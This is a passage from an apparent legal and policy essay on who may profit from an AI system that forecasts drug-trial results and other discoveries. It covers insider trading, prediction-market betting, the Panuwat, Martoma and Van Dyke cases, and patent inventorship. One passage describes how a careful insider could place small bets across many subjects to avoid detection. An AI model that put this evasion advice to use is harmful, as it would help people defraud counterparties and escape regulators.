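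In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), the Second Circuit held that officers and employees who had bought shares on the basis of undisclosed drilling results had broken the law. The court accepted that secrecy served a valuable corporate purpose while the company was buying land. The landowners, like the shareholders, had sold without knowing about the ore, but the company owed them no comparable duty, and land is not a security. The company owned the find and could exploit it, but the officers could not use it for themselves.

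The case also helps to decide when an uncertain forecast is important enough to count as material. The trial judge thought that one drill hole proved too little, and that the results became material only in April, after more drilling. The appeals court disagreed and weighed the probability of an event against its likely size, an approach the Supreme Court later adopted for mergers. Under the drug-trial forecast, a $40 share is worth $16, and a reasonable investor who trusted the predictor would want to know that.

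However, if the predictor has no public record, investors might see its 10% as just another guess, and a defendant could argue that it was immaterial. But the judges in Texas Gulf Sulphur treated the insiders' own eager buying as evidence that the drilling results mattered. An employee who stakes 80% of her savings on a forecast would likewise struggle to persuade a jury that she thought it unimportant.

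One of the company's directors, Francis Coates, waited for the press conference on 16 April and then ordered 2,000 shares for family trusts shortly before 10:20 a.m. The news did not appear on the Dow Jones ticker until 10:54. The Second Circuit held that he had also broken the law, because announcing something to a room of reporters does not immediately make it public. The company also faced a claim over a press release of 12 April that played down the discovery, which the judges sent back to the trial court. Silence about a valuable finding may be lawful, but a custodian that issues a misleading statement about it takes a separate legal risk.

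### Applying the rules to the drug trial

In the first case, a staff member who has signed a confidentiality agreement queries the predictor about the trial and sells shares short the next morning without telling anyone. This is misappropriation, because she has secretly used the custodian's information to trade. The sale is a securities transaction, the forecast is material and nonpublic, and a secret trade after a late-night query looks deliberate. For a prison sentence, prosecutors would also have to show that she acted wilfully. A defendant may avoid prison by proving that she did not know of the rule, but that is hard to prove for someone who has attended compliance training.

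She might try to use another AI system as cover. Axelrod and Engelmyer describe an insider who asks a chatbot about a company before trading and later claims its analysis was her real reason. Whether this would work depends on the court. In the Second Circuit, which covers New York, prosecutors need to prove only that the trader knowingly possessed inside information, so the chatbot's analysis might do little to help her. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many AI companies are based, has required proof in criminal cases that the trader used the information, so the analysis might raise a reasonable doubt there. An SEC rule from 2000 takes the stricter view, like the Second Circuit, but courts have followed the rule inconsistently, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

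Suppose she instead tips off a friend, who sells the shares. His liability derives from hers, as the Second Circuit held for one of Winans's stockbrokers. Prosecutors would have to show that she breached a duty for personal benefit and that he knew about the breach. The Supreme Court has accepted a gift of information to a trading relative or friend as such a benefit. The SEC already pursues people over tips of this kind. Law360's *Ex-Trader Accused Of Profiting From Cousin's Insider Info* reports charges against a retired commodities trader who allegedly bought shares in Kadmon Holdings in July 2021 using confidential information about its main drug and tipped off a friend.

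If the custodian itself sells the shares, it cannot deceive the source of the forecast, because it is the source. It is also a stranger to the buyers, so under *Chiarella* it has no duty to tell them anything. In the market described by Kyle's model, it would expect to make $12 million from a single auction, apparently without breaking any insider-trading rule. The appeals judges in the Winans case similarly thought that the *Journal* could perhaps have lawfully traded ahead of its own columns, ruining its reputation in the process, but that this gave its employees no right to do so.

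The custodian can also let others trade on the predictor's outputs. If its board allows staff to do so as a perk, they deceive nobody either, and a friend who receives an authorised forecast is not trading on anyone's breach of duty. A founder who wants to trade has to tell the custodian, which in practice means telling its board, whose members the founder may have chosen. Shareholders or a state attorney general might then sue for breach of fiduciary duty, but those claims depend on different rules and different plaintiffs. Separate rules also apply to bets on event contracts.

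The custodian loses part of this freedom when outsiders supply the data. If the drug company uploads unpublished trial results for a forecast, the custodian has probably promised to keep them confidential. If so, trading on the forecast would be misappropriation. Michael and colleagues warn that a confidentiality agreement may ban the recipient from using the information for any financial benefit, and that the risk extends beyond trading in the supplier's own shares. They also describe "cross-deal contamination", in which an AI system draws on one client's confidential material while working for another. A custodian that serves many drug companies could easily lose track of which forecasts rely on client secrets.

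Takeovers are another exception, where trading can be illegal without a breach of duty. A separate SEC rule, which the Supreme Court upheld as applied to O'Hagan's trades, bars people who hold nonpublic information about a tender offer from trading if they know, or should know, that it came from the bidder, the target or someone working for them. But if a predictor identified the likely target from public filings, the rule would probably not apply, because no nonpublic information would have come from either company.

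Burger would let the custodian trade because profits encourage forecasting, and some of the knowledge that goes into a good forecast may be useful elsewhere. Hirshleifer's analysis is less favorable, because a trade on foreknowledge can transfer a great deal of money without producing anything. The justices in *O'Hagan* objected to misappropriation partly because it gives a trader an advantage that others cannot overcome with research or skill. In principle, outsiders could overcome the custodian's advantage by building their own predictor from the same public papers. But if that takes hundreds of millions of dollars and several years, the possibility makes little difference to the pension fund that bought shares at $40 last week.

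### When the wording of a policy decides

A custodian's staff will mostly trade in other companies' shares, and their duties may depend on the wording of the custodian's insider-trading policy. A pending case shows how much that wording can matter.

Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a biopharmaceutical company, when he learned confidential information about its sale. Soon afterwards he bought call options in Incyte, another maker of cancer drugs. The idea was that a high price for Medivation would make investors value similar companies more highly. Lawyers call it shadow trading when someone uses secrets about one company to profit from the shares of another. The SEC sued Panuwat in 2021, in the first case of its kind.

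A California jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024 after an eight-day trial. Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC's First "Shadow Trading" Case* (2024) reports that Judge William Orrick upheld the verdict that September and ordered him to pay $321,197.40. This was the maximum penalty, three times his trading profit, which implies a profit of about $107,000. The judge also barred him from future violations of securities law, but refused the SEC's request to ban him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The Justice Department brought no criminal charges. According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*, the trial court reasoned that the two companies were in the same niche of the drug market, so news about one was material to the other. It also reasoned that Panuwat had breached his duty to Medivation by breaking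 its trading policy and a confidentiality agreement.

Medivation's policy banned employees from using its secrets to trade the securities of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. Panuwat says that this list is complete and that Incyte fit none of its categories, because the two companies' drugs treated different cancers. The trial judge read "including" as introducing examples. Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 11 June 2026. Panuwat argues that upholding the verdict would let companies adopt vague trading policies (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Pharma Exec Fights SEC 'Shadow Trading' Win At 9th Circ*).

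The judges seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s ‘Shadow Trading’ Case May Hinge on Company Policy Language* (2026). Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought its text clearly favoured Panuwat. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of the defence and suggested that the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing". VanDyke also pressed the SEC on what happens if the written policy permits a trade but the employee has a more general duty because his employer entrusted him with the information. The SEC's lawyer said that the court did not need to decide this. Akin expects Panuwat to get a new trial at most. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

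The general duty matters more for a custodian than it did for Medivation. Suppose an AI company's policy bans staff from trading its own shares and those of its business partners, but doesn't cover other companies, such as the drug company. If the judges decide that a written policy overrides the general duty, an employee who sells the drug company's shares might not be liable, and the policy's gaps would in effect permit such trades. The leaders who approve these policies also benefit from their gaps. If the SEC wins on the general duty, an employee could be liable even though no written rule covered her trade. Either way, a custodian can avoid the argument by banning private use of the predictor's outputs to trade any security, though it would still need some way to check compliance, such as approving trades in advance.

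A ban also needs someone willing to enforce it. Michael and colleagues mention the view that the current SEC may be less interested in novel theories such as shadow trading. Politics can also end an ordinary case. Law360's *SEC To End Insider Trading Case Against Pardoned Ex-Rep* reports that in August 2026 the SEC told a New York court it was dropping its insider-trading case against Stephen Buyer, a former Indiana congressman whom President Trump had pardoned two months earlier. A custodian's leaders might expect similar help if they have friends in government.

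### Two people who sold or used scientific foresight

Cheng Yi Liang was a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. He had access to an internal database that tracked the agency's reviews. For several years until his arrest in March 2011, he checked it for pending decisions, bought shares before approvals and sold short before rejections, using accounts in other people's names. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, he traded ahead of at least 27 announcements about 19 companies. Liang pleaded guilty to securities fraud and to making false statements by leaving the trading off his financial disclosure forms. In March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $3.8 million.

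Liang resembles the engineer with query access. He didn't need to forecast anything, because the FDA's files contained the answer, but like her he had a legitimate login, regular access to facts that could move share prices, and a salary far below the value of those facts. He also kept trading for years, although the database recorded activity that investigators could later compare with his trades.

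Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the safety monitoring committee for a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were jointly developing. He was also a paid consultant to Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at an affiliate of the hedge fund SAC Capital. In July 2008, Gilman told Martoma that the trial's results were disappointing, about two weeks before the companies presented them in full. SAC and its affiliate held large stakes in both companies. In little more than a week, they sold more than $960 million of Elan and Wyeth securities, partly to bet that the prices would fall. After the presentation, Elan's shares lost about 42% of their value and Wyeth's about 12%.

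The SEC put the profits and avoided losses at about $276 million, roughly 23 times what the insider expects from one drug trial in Kyle's model. The market for Elan and Wyeth shares was far deeper than the one in the model, and SAC already had a large sum invested. Gilman earned about $108,000 for consulting with Martoma, who received a bonus of more than $9 million for that year. A jury convicted Martoma in 2014, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Gilman, who avoided prosecution under an agreement, testified against Martoma and gave up his fees. SAC's affiliate agreed in 2013 to pay the SEC more than $600 million. Later that year, SAC companies pleaded guilty to insider trading in these and other shares, in a settlement that brought the total to $1.8 billion.

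The person who supplied the knowledge thus received about 0.04% of what it was worth to the fund. Someone with access to a predictor may likewise be willing to sell its answers for surprisingly little to a fund with the capital to exploit them. In both cases, the information belonged to someone who wanted it kept secret, a regulator in one and the companies running the trial in the other. If SAC had built a predictor that concluded from the published literature that bapineuzumab would fail, it could have sold the same shares on the same days without committing insider trading.

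### When the custodian is a government

If a government ran the predictor itself, it would be less clear that the answers are property. The leading case is *United States v. Blaszczak*. A consultant learned in advance from the federal agency that runs Medicare how its payments for certain treatments would change, and told a hedge fund, which bet against the affected companies. The jury acquitted the defendants of insider trading under the 1934 Act but convicted them under broader criminal wire fraud and securities fraud statutes, which require the theft of property or something similar.

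The Second Circuit upheld most of the convictions in 2019. It compared the agency's plans to the columns in *Carpenter* and concluded that both were confidential property. In 2020, in *Kelly v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that officials who had closed traffic lanes to punish a political opponent had misused regulatory power but had not tried to obtain property. It then told the Second Circuit to reconsider *Blaszczak*. In December 2022 a divided panel reversed itself, holding that a planned regulation is an exercise of government power and that an agency doesn't lose anything it could sell when the plan leaks.

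A scientific forecast falls somewhere between a regulation and a newspaper column. If a government laboratory licenses its predictor's answers to drug companies, the answers look commercial, and *Carpenter* seems the better comparison. If it uses them only to decide which drugs to approve, a court might follow *Blaszczak*. But *Blaszczak* concerned the broader criminal statutes, so prosecutors can still bring an insider-trading case under the 1934 Act if they can prove deception and a breach of duty. The SEC brought such a case as early as 1969, when it punished a brokerage, Blyth & Co., for trading on confidential Treasury information that a Federal Reserve Bank employee had leaked.

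Congress made the duty explicit in the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012. Members of Congress, their staff, federal judges and executive-branch employees owe a duty of trust and confidence to the government and citizens of the United States when they learn material nonpublic information through their work. A federal scientist who sold the drug company's shares based on the government predictor's output would breach this duty. Because the duty is also owed to citizens, the exception for authorised trading may be narrower. Under the footnote in *O'Hagan* about people with two duties, an agency head's permission might not be enough, since the scientist would still be deceiving the public. No court seems to have tested this reading.

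The Act binds federal officials and employees, but not the contractor employees who make up most of the staff at the US national laboratories. If one of those laboratories ran the predictor, prosecutors might have to rely on ordinary misappropriation from the laboratory or the government. The Act also doesn't obviously stop a government from trading for the public's benefit, which would be a strange use of a research agency but would send the profits to taxpayers.

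### The European approach

European Union law defines insider dealing by the information the trader holds. Under the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, inside information is precise, has not been made public, concerns particular companies or securities, and would probably affect prices significantly if it came out. People who have it through their job may not trade on it, and neither may anyone else who knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. Prosecutors don't have to identify a duty or a deceived source, so Chiarella would have lost under this law. The regulation covers securities traded on EU markets wherever the trader is. It would apply to LawZero's staff even without the planned Berlin office, but the office would put staff within easy reach of a European regulator.

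This approach could cover the custodian itself, which US law mostly doesn't. The obstacle is that, under the regulation's preamble, research and estimates based on public data are not in themselves inside information. But research may count if the market routinely expects its publication and it helps to set prices, or if it contains views from a recognised commentator or institution that could move prices. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a journalist under older rules, and held that advance knowledge of an article about a takeover rumour could be inside information.

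An obscure custodian that quietly sold shares on a forecast its predictor made from public papers would probably be legally safe in Europe too. A custodian famous for publishing accurate forecasts might not be, because investors would react to its next forecast, which it would know before they did. Its legal risk would therefore grow with its reputation, even though its predictor had not changed.

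## Betting on prediction markets and futures

To bet on a drug trial by short selling, an insider has to find a company whose share price depends on the result, borrow its shares, and hope that nothing else moves the price first. An event contract lets her bet on the trial itself. It pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known prediction markets, list contracts on elections, wars, product launches and many other events.

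### Why event contracts suit someone with one good forecast

Knowing about an event doesn't always tell a trader what prices will do, as Whitney found with cotton and the participants in Elm Wealth's experiment found with shares and bonds. The buyer of an event contract avoids this problem, because the event's probability determines the contract's value. If the chance is 10%, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 10 cents.

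Prediction markets can also cover events that don't affect any company. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would move few share prices, but someone who had already seen one could profit from a contract on when a proof would appear.

The buyer also pays the whole price in advance, so she can't lose more than that, and no broker will ask her for collateral. A false rumour that the trial has succeeded could ruin someone who has borrowed heavily to sell the shares short, but it would only let the buyer of event contracts bet on failure at a lower price.

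Some venues also hide who is betting. On Polymarket's international exchange, people trade through cryptocurrency wallets, and the public can see each wallet's bets but not its owner's name.

The main drawback is that somebody has to list a contract whose wording matches the forecast. "The trial succeeds" might mean that the drug meets the trial's main goal, or that regulators approve it by a certain date, and the predictor may give these very different probabilities. PTG, a group of trading firms, told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, that settlement should be based on objective, verifiable data (PTG, 2026).

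### Betting on the drug trial

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if the trial fails. Traders put the chance of failure at 50%, so the contract costs 50 cents. The predictor's estimate is 90%, so the insider values the contract at 90 cents. She expects to gain 40 cents on a stake of 50 cents, a return of 80%. The short sale has the same expected return, $24 for every $30 at risk.

Fees and thin trading reduce this. Suppose the exchange charges 0.07 × price × (1 − price) per contract, a formula that Kalshi has used, and that only 10,000 contracts are on offer at each price:

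| Price per contract | Fee for 10,000 | Expected profit on 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $175 | $3,825 |
| $0.60 | $168 | $2,832 |
| $0.70 | $147 | $1,853 |
| $0.80 | $112 | $888 |
| $0.90 | $63 | −$63 |

She stops before the last row, after buying 40,000 contracts for $26,000 plus $602 in fees. If the trial fails, she gains $13,398, and if it succeeds, she loses $26,602. Her expected profit is $9,398. If all 40,000 contracts had been on offer at 50 cents, her expected profit would have been $15,300, so thin trading costs her about ten times as much as the fees.

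In Kyle's model she expected $12 million from selling the shares, roughly 1,300 times as much. An insider with enough capital would therefore have little reason to trade this contract. It is more useful to someone with modest savings, or with a forecast that no share price reflects.

The predictor's custodian could bet far more on futures than on any prediction market, because futures markets are much deeper. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a fixed price on a later date. If the predictor predicted a poor harvest, the custodian could buy wheat futures. But the price of wheat also depends on demand, stocks and exports, so the custodian would face Whitney's problem.

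### What commodities law forbids

The Commodity Exchange Act governs futures and swaps, a broad class of derivatives that includes at least some event contracts. The main rule used against insiders under the Act is Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 and modelled on Rule 10b-5, the securities rule against fraud. It bans manipulative and deceptive devices in connection with these contracts. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that the rule does not expressly ban insider trading, and that material information has helped to set prices since futures and swaps began.

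Commodity markets depend on people trading on private information. A grain company that has measured its own harvest may sell futures before anyone else learns the figures, and futures exist partly to protect such companies from price changes. When the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1, it said firms could continue to trade on nonpublic information they had obtained lawfully. A custodian that makes its own forecasts from public data is in much the same position as the grain company, so it can probably trade futures and event contracts at least as freely as shares.

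Its employees have less freedom to bet. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that these markets typically have no shareholders to whom an insider owes a fiduciary duty, so the classical theory of insider trading rarely applies. The misappropriation theory would still cover an employee who secretly bets on her employer's confidential forecast. But the employer's consent matters more than it does in share trading. A drug company cannot excuse its executives from the duty they owe to shareholders when they trade its shares on secret trial results. If it allowed them to bet on the trial through an event contract, they would arguably deceive nobody.

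This loophole may not cover bets on the drug trial. Federal law treats some contracts on events at a single company as security-based swaps if the event directly affects that company's finances. The SEC regulates these swaps, and Rule 10b-5 applies to them. A contract on a trial that will decide whether a share is worth $70 or $10 might well qualify.

The CFTC's enforcement division set out its view in an advisory on 25 February 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), the advisory describes two kinds of trader who may break exchange rules or federal law. The first trades on confidential information in breach of an existing duty of trust, such as a duty to an employer. The second has direct or indirect influence over the event. This second category could matter to a custodian, because publishing its forecast might lead the drug company to abandon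 the trial. An advisory cannot create new offences, and a court would still have to find fraud or manipulation.

The Act is stricter with federal employees and agents. It bans them from using nonpublic information from their jobs to trade futures or swaps for personal gain, if the information could affect prices. It also bans stealing such information or passing it on for others to trade on. Lawyers call this the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the actor's film *Trading Places*, in which two brokers try to profit from a stolen crop report. A similar leak happened in 1905, when a government statistician gave cotton figures to speculators. Prosecutors don't have to show that the employee deceived anyone, so a supervisor's permission would probably not protect a scientist who used a government predictor's forecasts to place bets.

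### Swap or wager?

These rules apply only if the event contract is a swap or another product the Act covers. The Act defines swaps to include contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Almost any event has some economic consequence, so courts disagree about how direct the link must be. Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* warns that federal enforcement authority depends on how that dispute is resolved.

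In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the sports contracts of Novig, a prediction market, were not swaps, and refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against the company (Tupikova, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*, 2026). Defendants in insider-trading cases now similarly argue that they were only gambling.

The argument would be weak in the drug-trial example, because the result decides most of a listed company's value. It would be stronger for a contract on a mathematical proof. An insider worried about commodities law might therefore prefer to bet on science with no obvious commercial use, though she could still face wire fraud charges for taking her employer's confidential information.

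### Four episodes from AI companies and the military

Most of the known cases involve technology companies' own plans and data, and one involves a military secret. None involves a scientific predictor, so they are only analogies for how people with privileged access to one might behave.

In early 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that the firing followed an internal investigation. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades. A spokesperson said company policy bans using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

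Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that outsiders found 77 suspicious positions since March 2023 in Polymarket's public trading records. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486. This pattern looks like insider trading, but one person can own several wallets, and some of the owners may have followed a rumour or copied other bettors. The records alone don't show that anyone at OpenAI was involved.

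In May 2026 the Justice Department charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with insider trading on Polymarket. Prosecutors allege that in late 2025 he used an internal tool to look up the year's top-trending searches, then bet on which celebrities would appear in Google's annual ranking. He allegedly wagered $2.7 million (LatestLY, *US Justice Department Charges Google Engineer with USD 1.2 Million Insider Trading*) and made a profit of more than $1.2 million (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). According to LatestLY, the authorities said the public blockchain and Polymarket's cooperation allowed them to identify the bets. In September Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

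In the alleged method, someone with a legitimate login looks up an answer that the company will publish in a few weeks and bets on it. A custodian's engineer could do something similar.

The other prosecution is the first criminal case over alleged insider trading on a prediction market. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier, with using classified information about the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), Van Dyke allegedly helped to plan the raid, opened a Polymarket account on 26 December, and spent $33,934 on contracts that paid more than $400,000. That implies an average price of about 8 cents per dollar of payout. Foreknowledge earns the most per dollar staked on events that other traders consider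 unlikely.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026. His lawyers say he could have relied on public information and that the contracts were bets, not swaps. Judge Margaret Garnett left the question of whether they were swaps for the trial, and it could decide three of the five charges. Prosecutors argue that the contracts "are inherently economic" and would count as swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's test, according to Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026). When a defence lawyer argued in October that Maduro's removal had no direct economic consequence, Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth, as Fisher reports in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026).

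Garnett has also barred the defendant's lawyers from telling jurors that keeping his nondisclosure agreements is a defence to insider trading. The ruling matters for custodians whose staff sign only a promise not to disclose the predictor's answers, because an employee who bets on a forecast without telling anyone may have kept that promise and still be guilty.

### Bets that nobody notices

Polymarket says it flagged Van Dyke's trading to the authorities. Prosecutors describe a conspicuous pattern in which he opened a new account, placed large bets at long odds on a secret operation, and asked for the account to be deleted after he withdrew the money. In the Google case, investigators could compare a public record of bets with the short list of people who could see the rankings early.

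A careful insider at a custodian would be harder to find. She could use an old account, bet a few thousand dollars at a time across many subjects, and lose about one bet in ten, so that her record looked like a skilled amateur's. Investigators who suspected a leak about the drug trial would probably start with the drug company, its contractors and the hospitals. They might never think of a laboratory that had no connection to the trial and had used only published papers. Only the custodian's own record of queries would link her to the forecast.

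The known cases therefore give a minimum for how often people with privileged access bet on what they know, and they probably overrepresent the greedy and the careless. They can't be used to estimate the true number. Even the 77 flagged positions could include innocent bets and miss insider bets too small to attract notice.

### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Some people think insiders should bet, because a prediction market exists to produce accurate probabilities and nobody can correct a wrong price better than someone who knows the answer. The law professor Henry Manne made a similar case for insider trading in shares in the 1960s. Prediction market companies have used the argument in their own interest. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information and described their bets as a "signal".

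The drug-trial bet partly supports the argument. After the insider has bought every contract offered at 80 cents or less, the next seller wants 90 cents, so the market price now implies a chance of success close to 10%. A patient deciding whether to join the trial can see that. The sellers lose an expected $10,000 between them, which is a small price for such a forecast if the custodian would otherwise have kept it secret.

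But the custodian could also publish the forecast, which would give patients the same number sooner, along with the reasons for it, without anyone losing money to an insider. Some early knowledge also has hardly any social value. Learning in November which celebrities will top a search ranking in December helps almost nobody make a better decision, so bets on it mostly move money between people, as in Hirshleifer's corn example.

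Somebody was on the other side of each winning contract, though it can be hard to say who. At the October hearing, one of Van Dyke's lawyers argued that the alleged bets had defrauded nobody, asking, "Who does he pay restitution to?" If ordinary traders expect to meet insiders, they will demand better prices or stop trading. The market will then be thinner, and it may be less accurate even on questions where no insider knows the answer. PTG calls fair access to event-relevant information a precondition of market quality. Its members have an interest in this, because firms that continuously offer to buy and sell are often the ones who lose to insiders, but the point doesn't depend on their motives.

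A bet can also change what the insider does. Suppose the predictor's Explainer suggests that the trial will fail because the dose is too low. The drug company might be able to correct the dose, but an employee who has bet on failure has a reason not to report the problem. Similarly, if a contract pays only when the custodian announces a new battery material by 30 June, a director who has bet against it can win by delaying the announcement until July. This harm is worse than the traders' losses because it falls on people who never chose to enter the market.

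Accurate prices can also reveal things that ought to stay secret. If the price of a contract on an invasion jumps a week before the attack, the target may take it as a warning. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) has told the CFTC that officials with inside information could easily abuse contracts on terrorism, assassination and war. A custodian also has secrets, some of them dangerous, and rivals could learn where to look from a sudden price change in a contract on an obscure technical question.

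### Exchange rules and new legislation

The exchanges now officially forbid insider trading, which they once seemed to welcome. Garnett noted that everyone who joins Polymarket must agree not to bet on inside information. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that American exchanges registered with the CFTC also have an independent duty to monitor trading. Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,397.58, which comprised $5,397.58 in profits and a $15,000 penalty. In April 2026 it published disciplinary notices against three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A $15,000 penalty would do little to deter the founder of an AI company.

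Congress has focused on contracts about particular subjects. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. It was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber (Grigera Naón, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, 2026), and it then went to the House. The bill would have kept contracts like those in the Van Dyke case off registered exchanges, but it would not ban contracts on drug trials, product launches or scientific discoveries.

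On 23 November the CFTC approved a rule on reporting data about certain event contracts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). Investigators could then compare a custodian's staff list with the names of traders who won bets on questions that its predictor had answered.

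These safeguards are weaker on offshore exchanges. US law doesn't require a foreign exchange that never registers with the CFTC to monitor its customers or report who they are, and the DEATH BETS Act would bind only registered exchanges. Prosecutors can still charge an American employee who bets there, since she is still deceiving her employer, but they would need the exchange's help, or a mistake on her part, to connect the wallet to her name. If both the employee and the exchange are outside the United States, the CFTC may have no practical way to take action against either.

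## Patenting what the predictor finds

A patent on a better drug can make money for much longer than a bet on the drug trial, which pays once, when the result comes out. The patent's owner can stop everyone else from making or selling the drug for up to 20 years from the filing date. But the insider has to turn the predictor's answer into something a patent office will accept, and then keep it from her employer.

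### From 10,000 compounds to one application

Suppose the insider asks the predictor about 10,000 altered versions of the failing molecule. For each one, the statement y is "this compound slows the disease in mice at a safe dose". The top three get probabilities of 30%, 25% and 20%, and a colleague in the laboratory makes and tests them. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is

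1 − 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 58%.

A chemist without the predictor, whose guesses each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, would have to test about 870 compounds to do as well.

One of the three compounds works in mice, and someone files a patent application. To be patentable, the compound must have a use. In *Brenner v. Manson* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that a chemical doesn't qualify if its only use is as a subject for further research. The application must also enable the invention, which means describing it well enough for skilled chemists to make and use it without undue experimentation. The predictor's answer suggests a use but doesn't prove it. In a 2005 dispute over a treatment for prostate cancer, the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, refused to let applicants patent "respectable guesses" about what might work. A predicted 30% chance of success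 is such a guess. The mouse results supply the missing evidence, since patent law doesn't require trials in humans.

The compound must also be new, so it can't have appeared in an earlier publication, patent or product. The predictor can help check this, though an ordinary database search may do just as well.

Finally, the compound must not have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Under the statute, it doesn't matter how the inventor found it. An ordinary chemist with 10,000 candidates and no predictor has no particular reason to pick these three. Exclusive access therefore helps the custodian pass the test, because results that the predictor makes routine still look inventive to people without it.

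### Who conceived the compound?

A patent also needs an inventor, and the Federal Circuit has held that US law requires the inventor to be a natural person, according to Justia's summary of *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The court ruled against Stephen Thaler, who has spent years trying to have DABUS, an AI system he built, recognised as an inventor. He named it as the sole inventor of a food container and an emergency light beacon.

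That left open what happens when a person uses AI. In 2024 the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners to ask whether the person had contributed significantly, using a test designed for joint inventors. It withdrew that advice in November 2025. Under USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), AI systems are tools, like laboratory equipment, and someone working alone with one must meet the ordinary test of conception, which requires a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see this as a change of emphasis, because the office now wants examiners to be readier to grant patents although the court decisions behind the guidance are the same.

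Typing a goal into the predictor doesn't count as conceiving the compound. But after reading the answer, the insider knows the compound's exact structure. The USPTO also asks whether a person knew every element of the invention clearly enough that making it would take only ordinary skill. Under that test, she may conceive the compound by reading its structure on her screen. A stricter judge might hold that the idea has to form in her own mind, and that copying it from a screen doesn't count. If a colleague had given her the structure, he would be the inventor, but the predictor can't be the inventor because it isn't a person.

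A rule that only humans can invent can therefore reward whoever typed the query. The engineers who trained the predictor did far more of the work, but they may never have heard of the compound. The colleague who tested it may not qualify as an inventor either. Government scientists showed that the AIDS drug AZT worked against HIV in human cells, but in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994) the Federal Circuit held that they were not joint inventors on most of the patents, because the company's scientists already had the complete idea. If the insider and her colleague apply together, each must have made a significant contribution relative to the whole invention, and possibly neither did.

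European law seems more generous to applicants. In *T 0528/25* (2026), a Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) rejected an application because Thaler named himself as the inventor but also said that DABUS had conceived the container, and the two statements conflicted. But the board reasoned that inventing with AI also takes some human input, so an applicant can in principle name a person who made a causal contribution as the inventor. It declined to decide how large that contribution must be.

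The board also described two national rulings. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that an inventor must have significantly influenced the overall success, but that the type and intensity of the contribution are not decisive. In 2025 a Swiss court accepted Thaler as the inventor because he had helped provide data and train DABUS, and had recognised its output as an invention. Under the Swiss reasoning, a founder who oversaw the predictor's training and then picked a compound from its list might have a better claim than the engineer who typed the query.

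The UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that British law also requires a human inventor, and that owning the machine gives no right to a patent. The court added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used his machine, DABUS, as a sophisticated tool.

### When nobody conceived it

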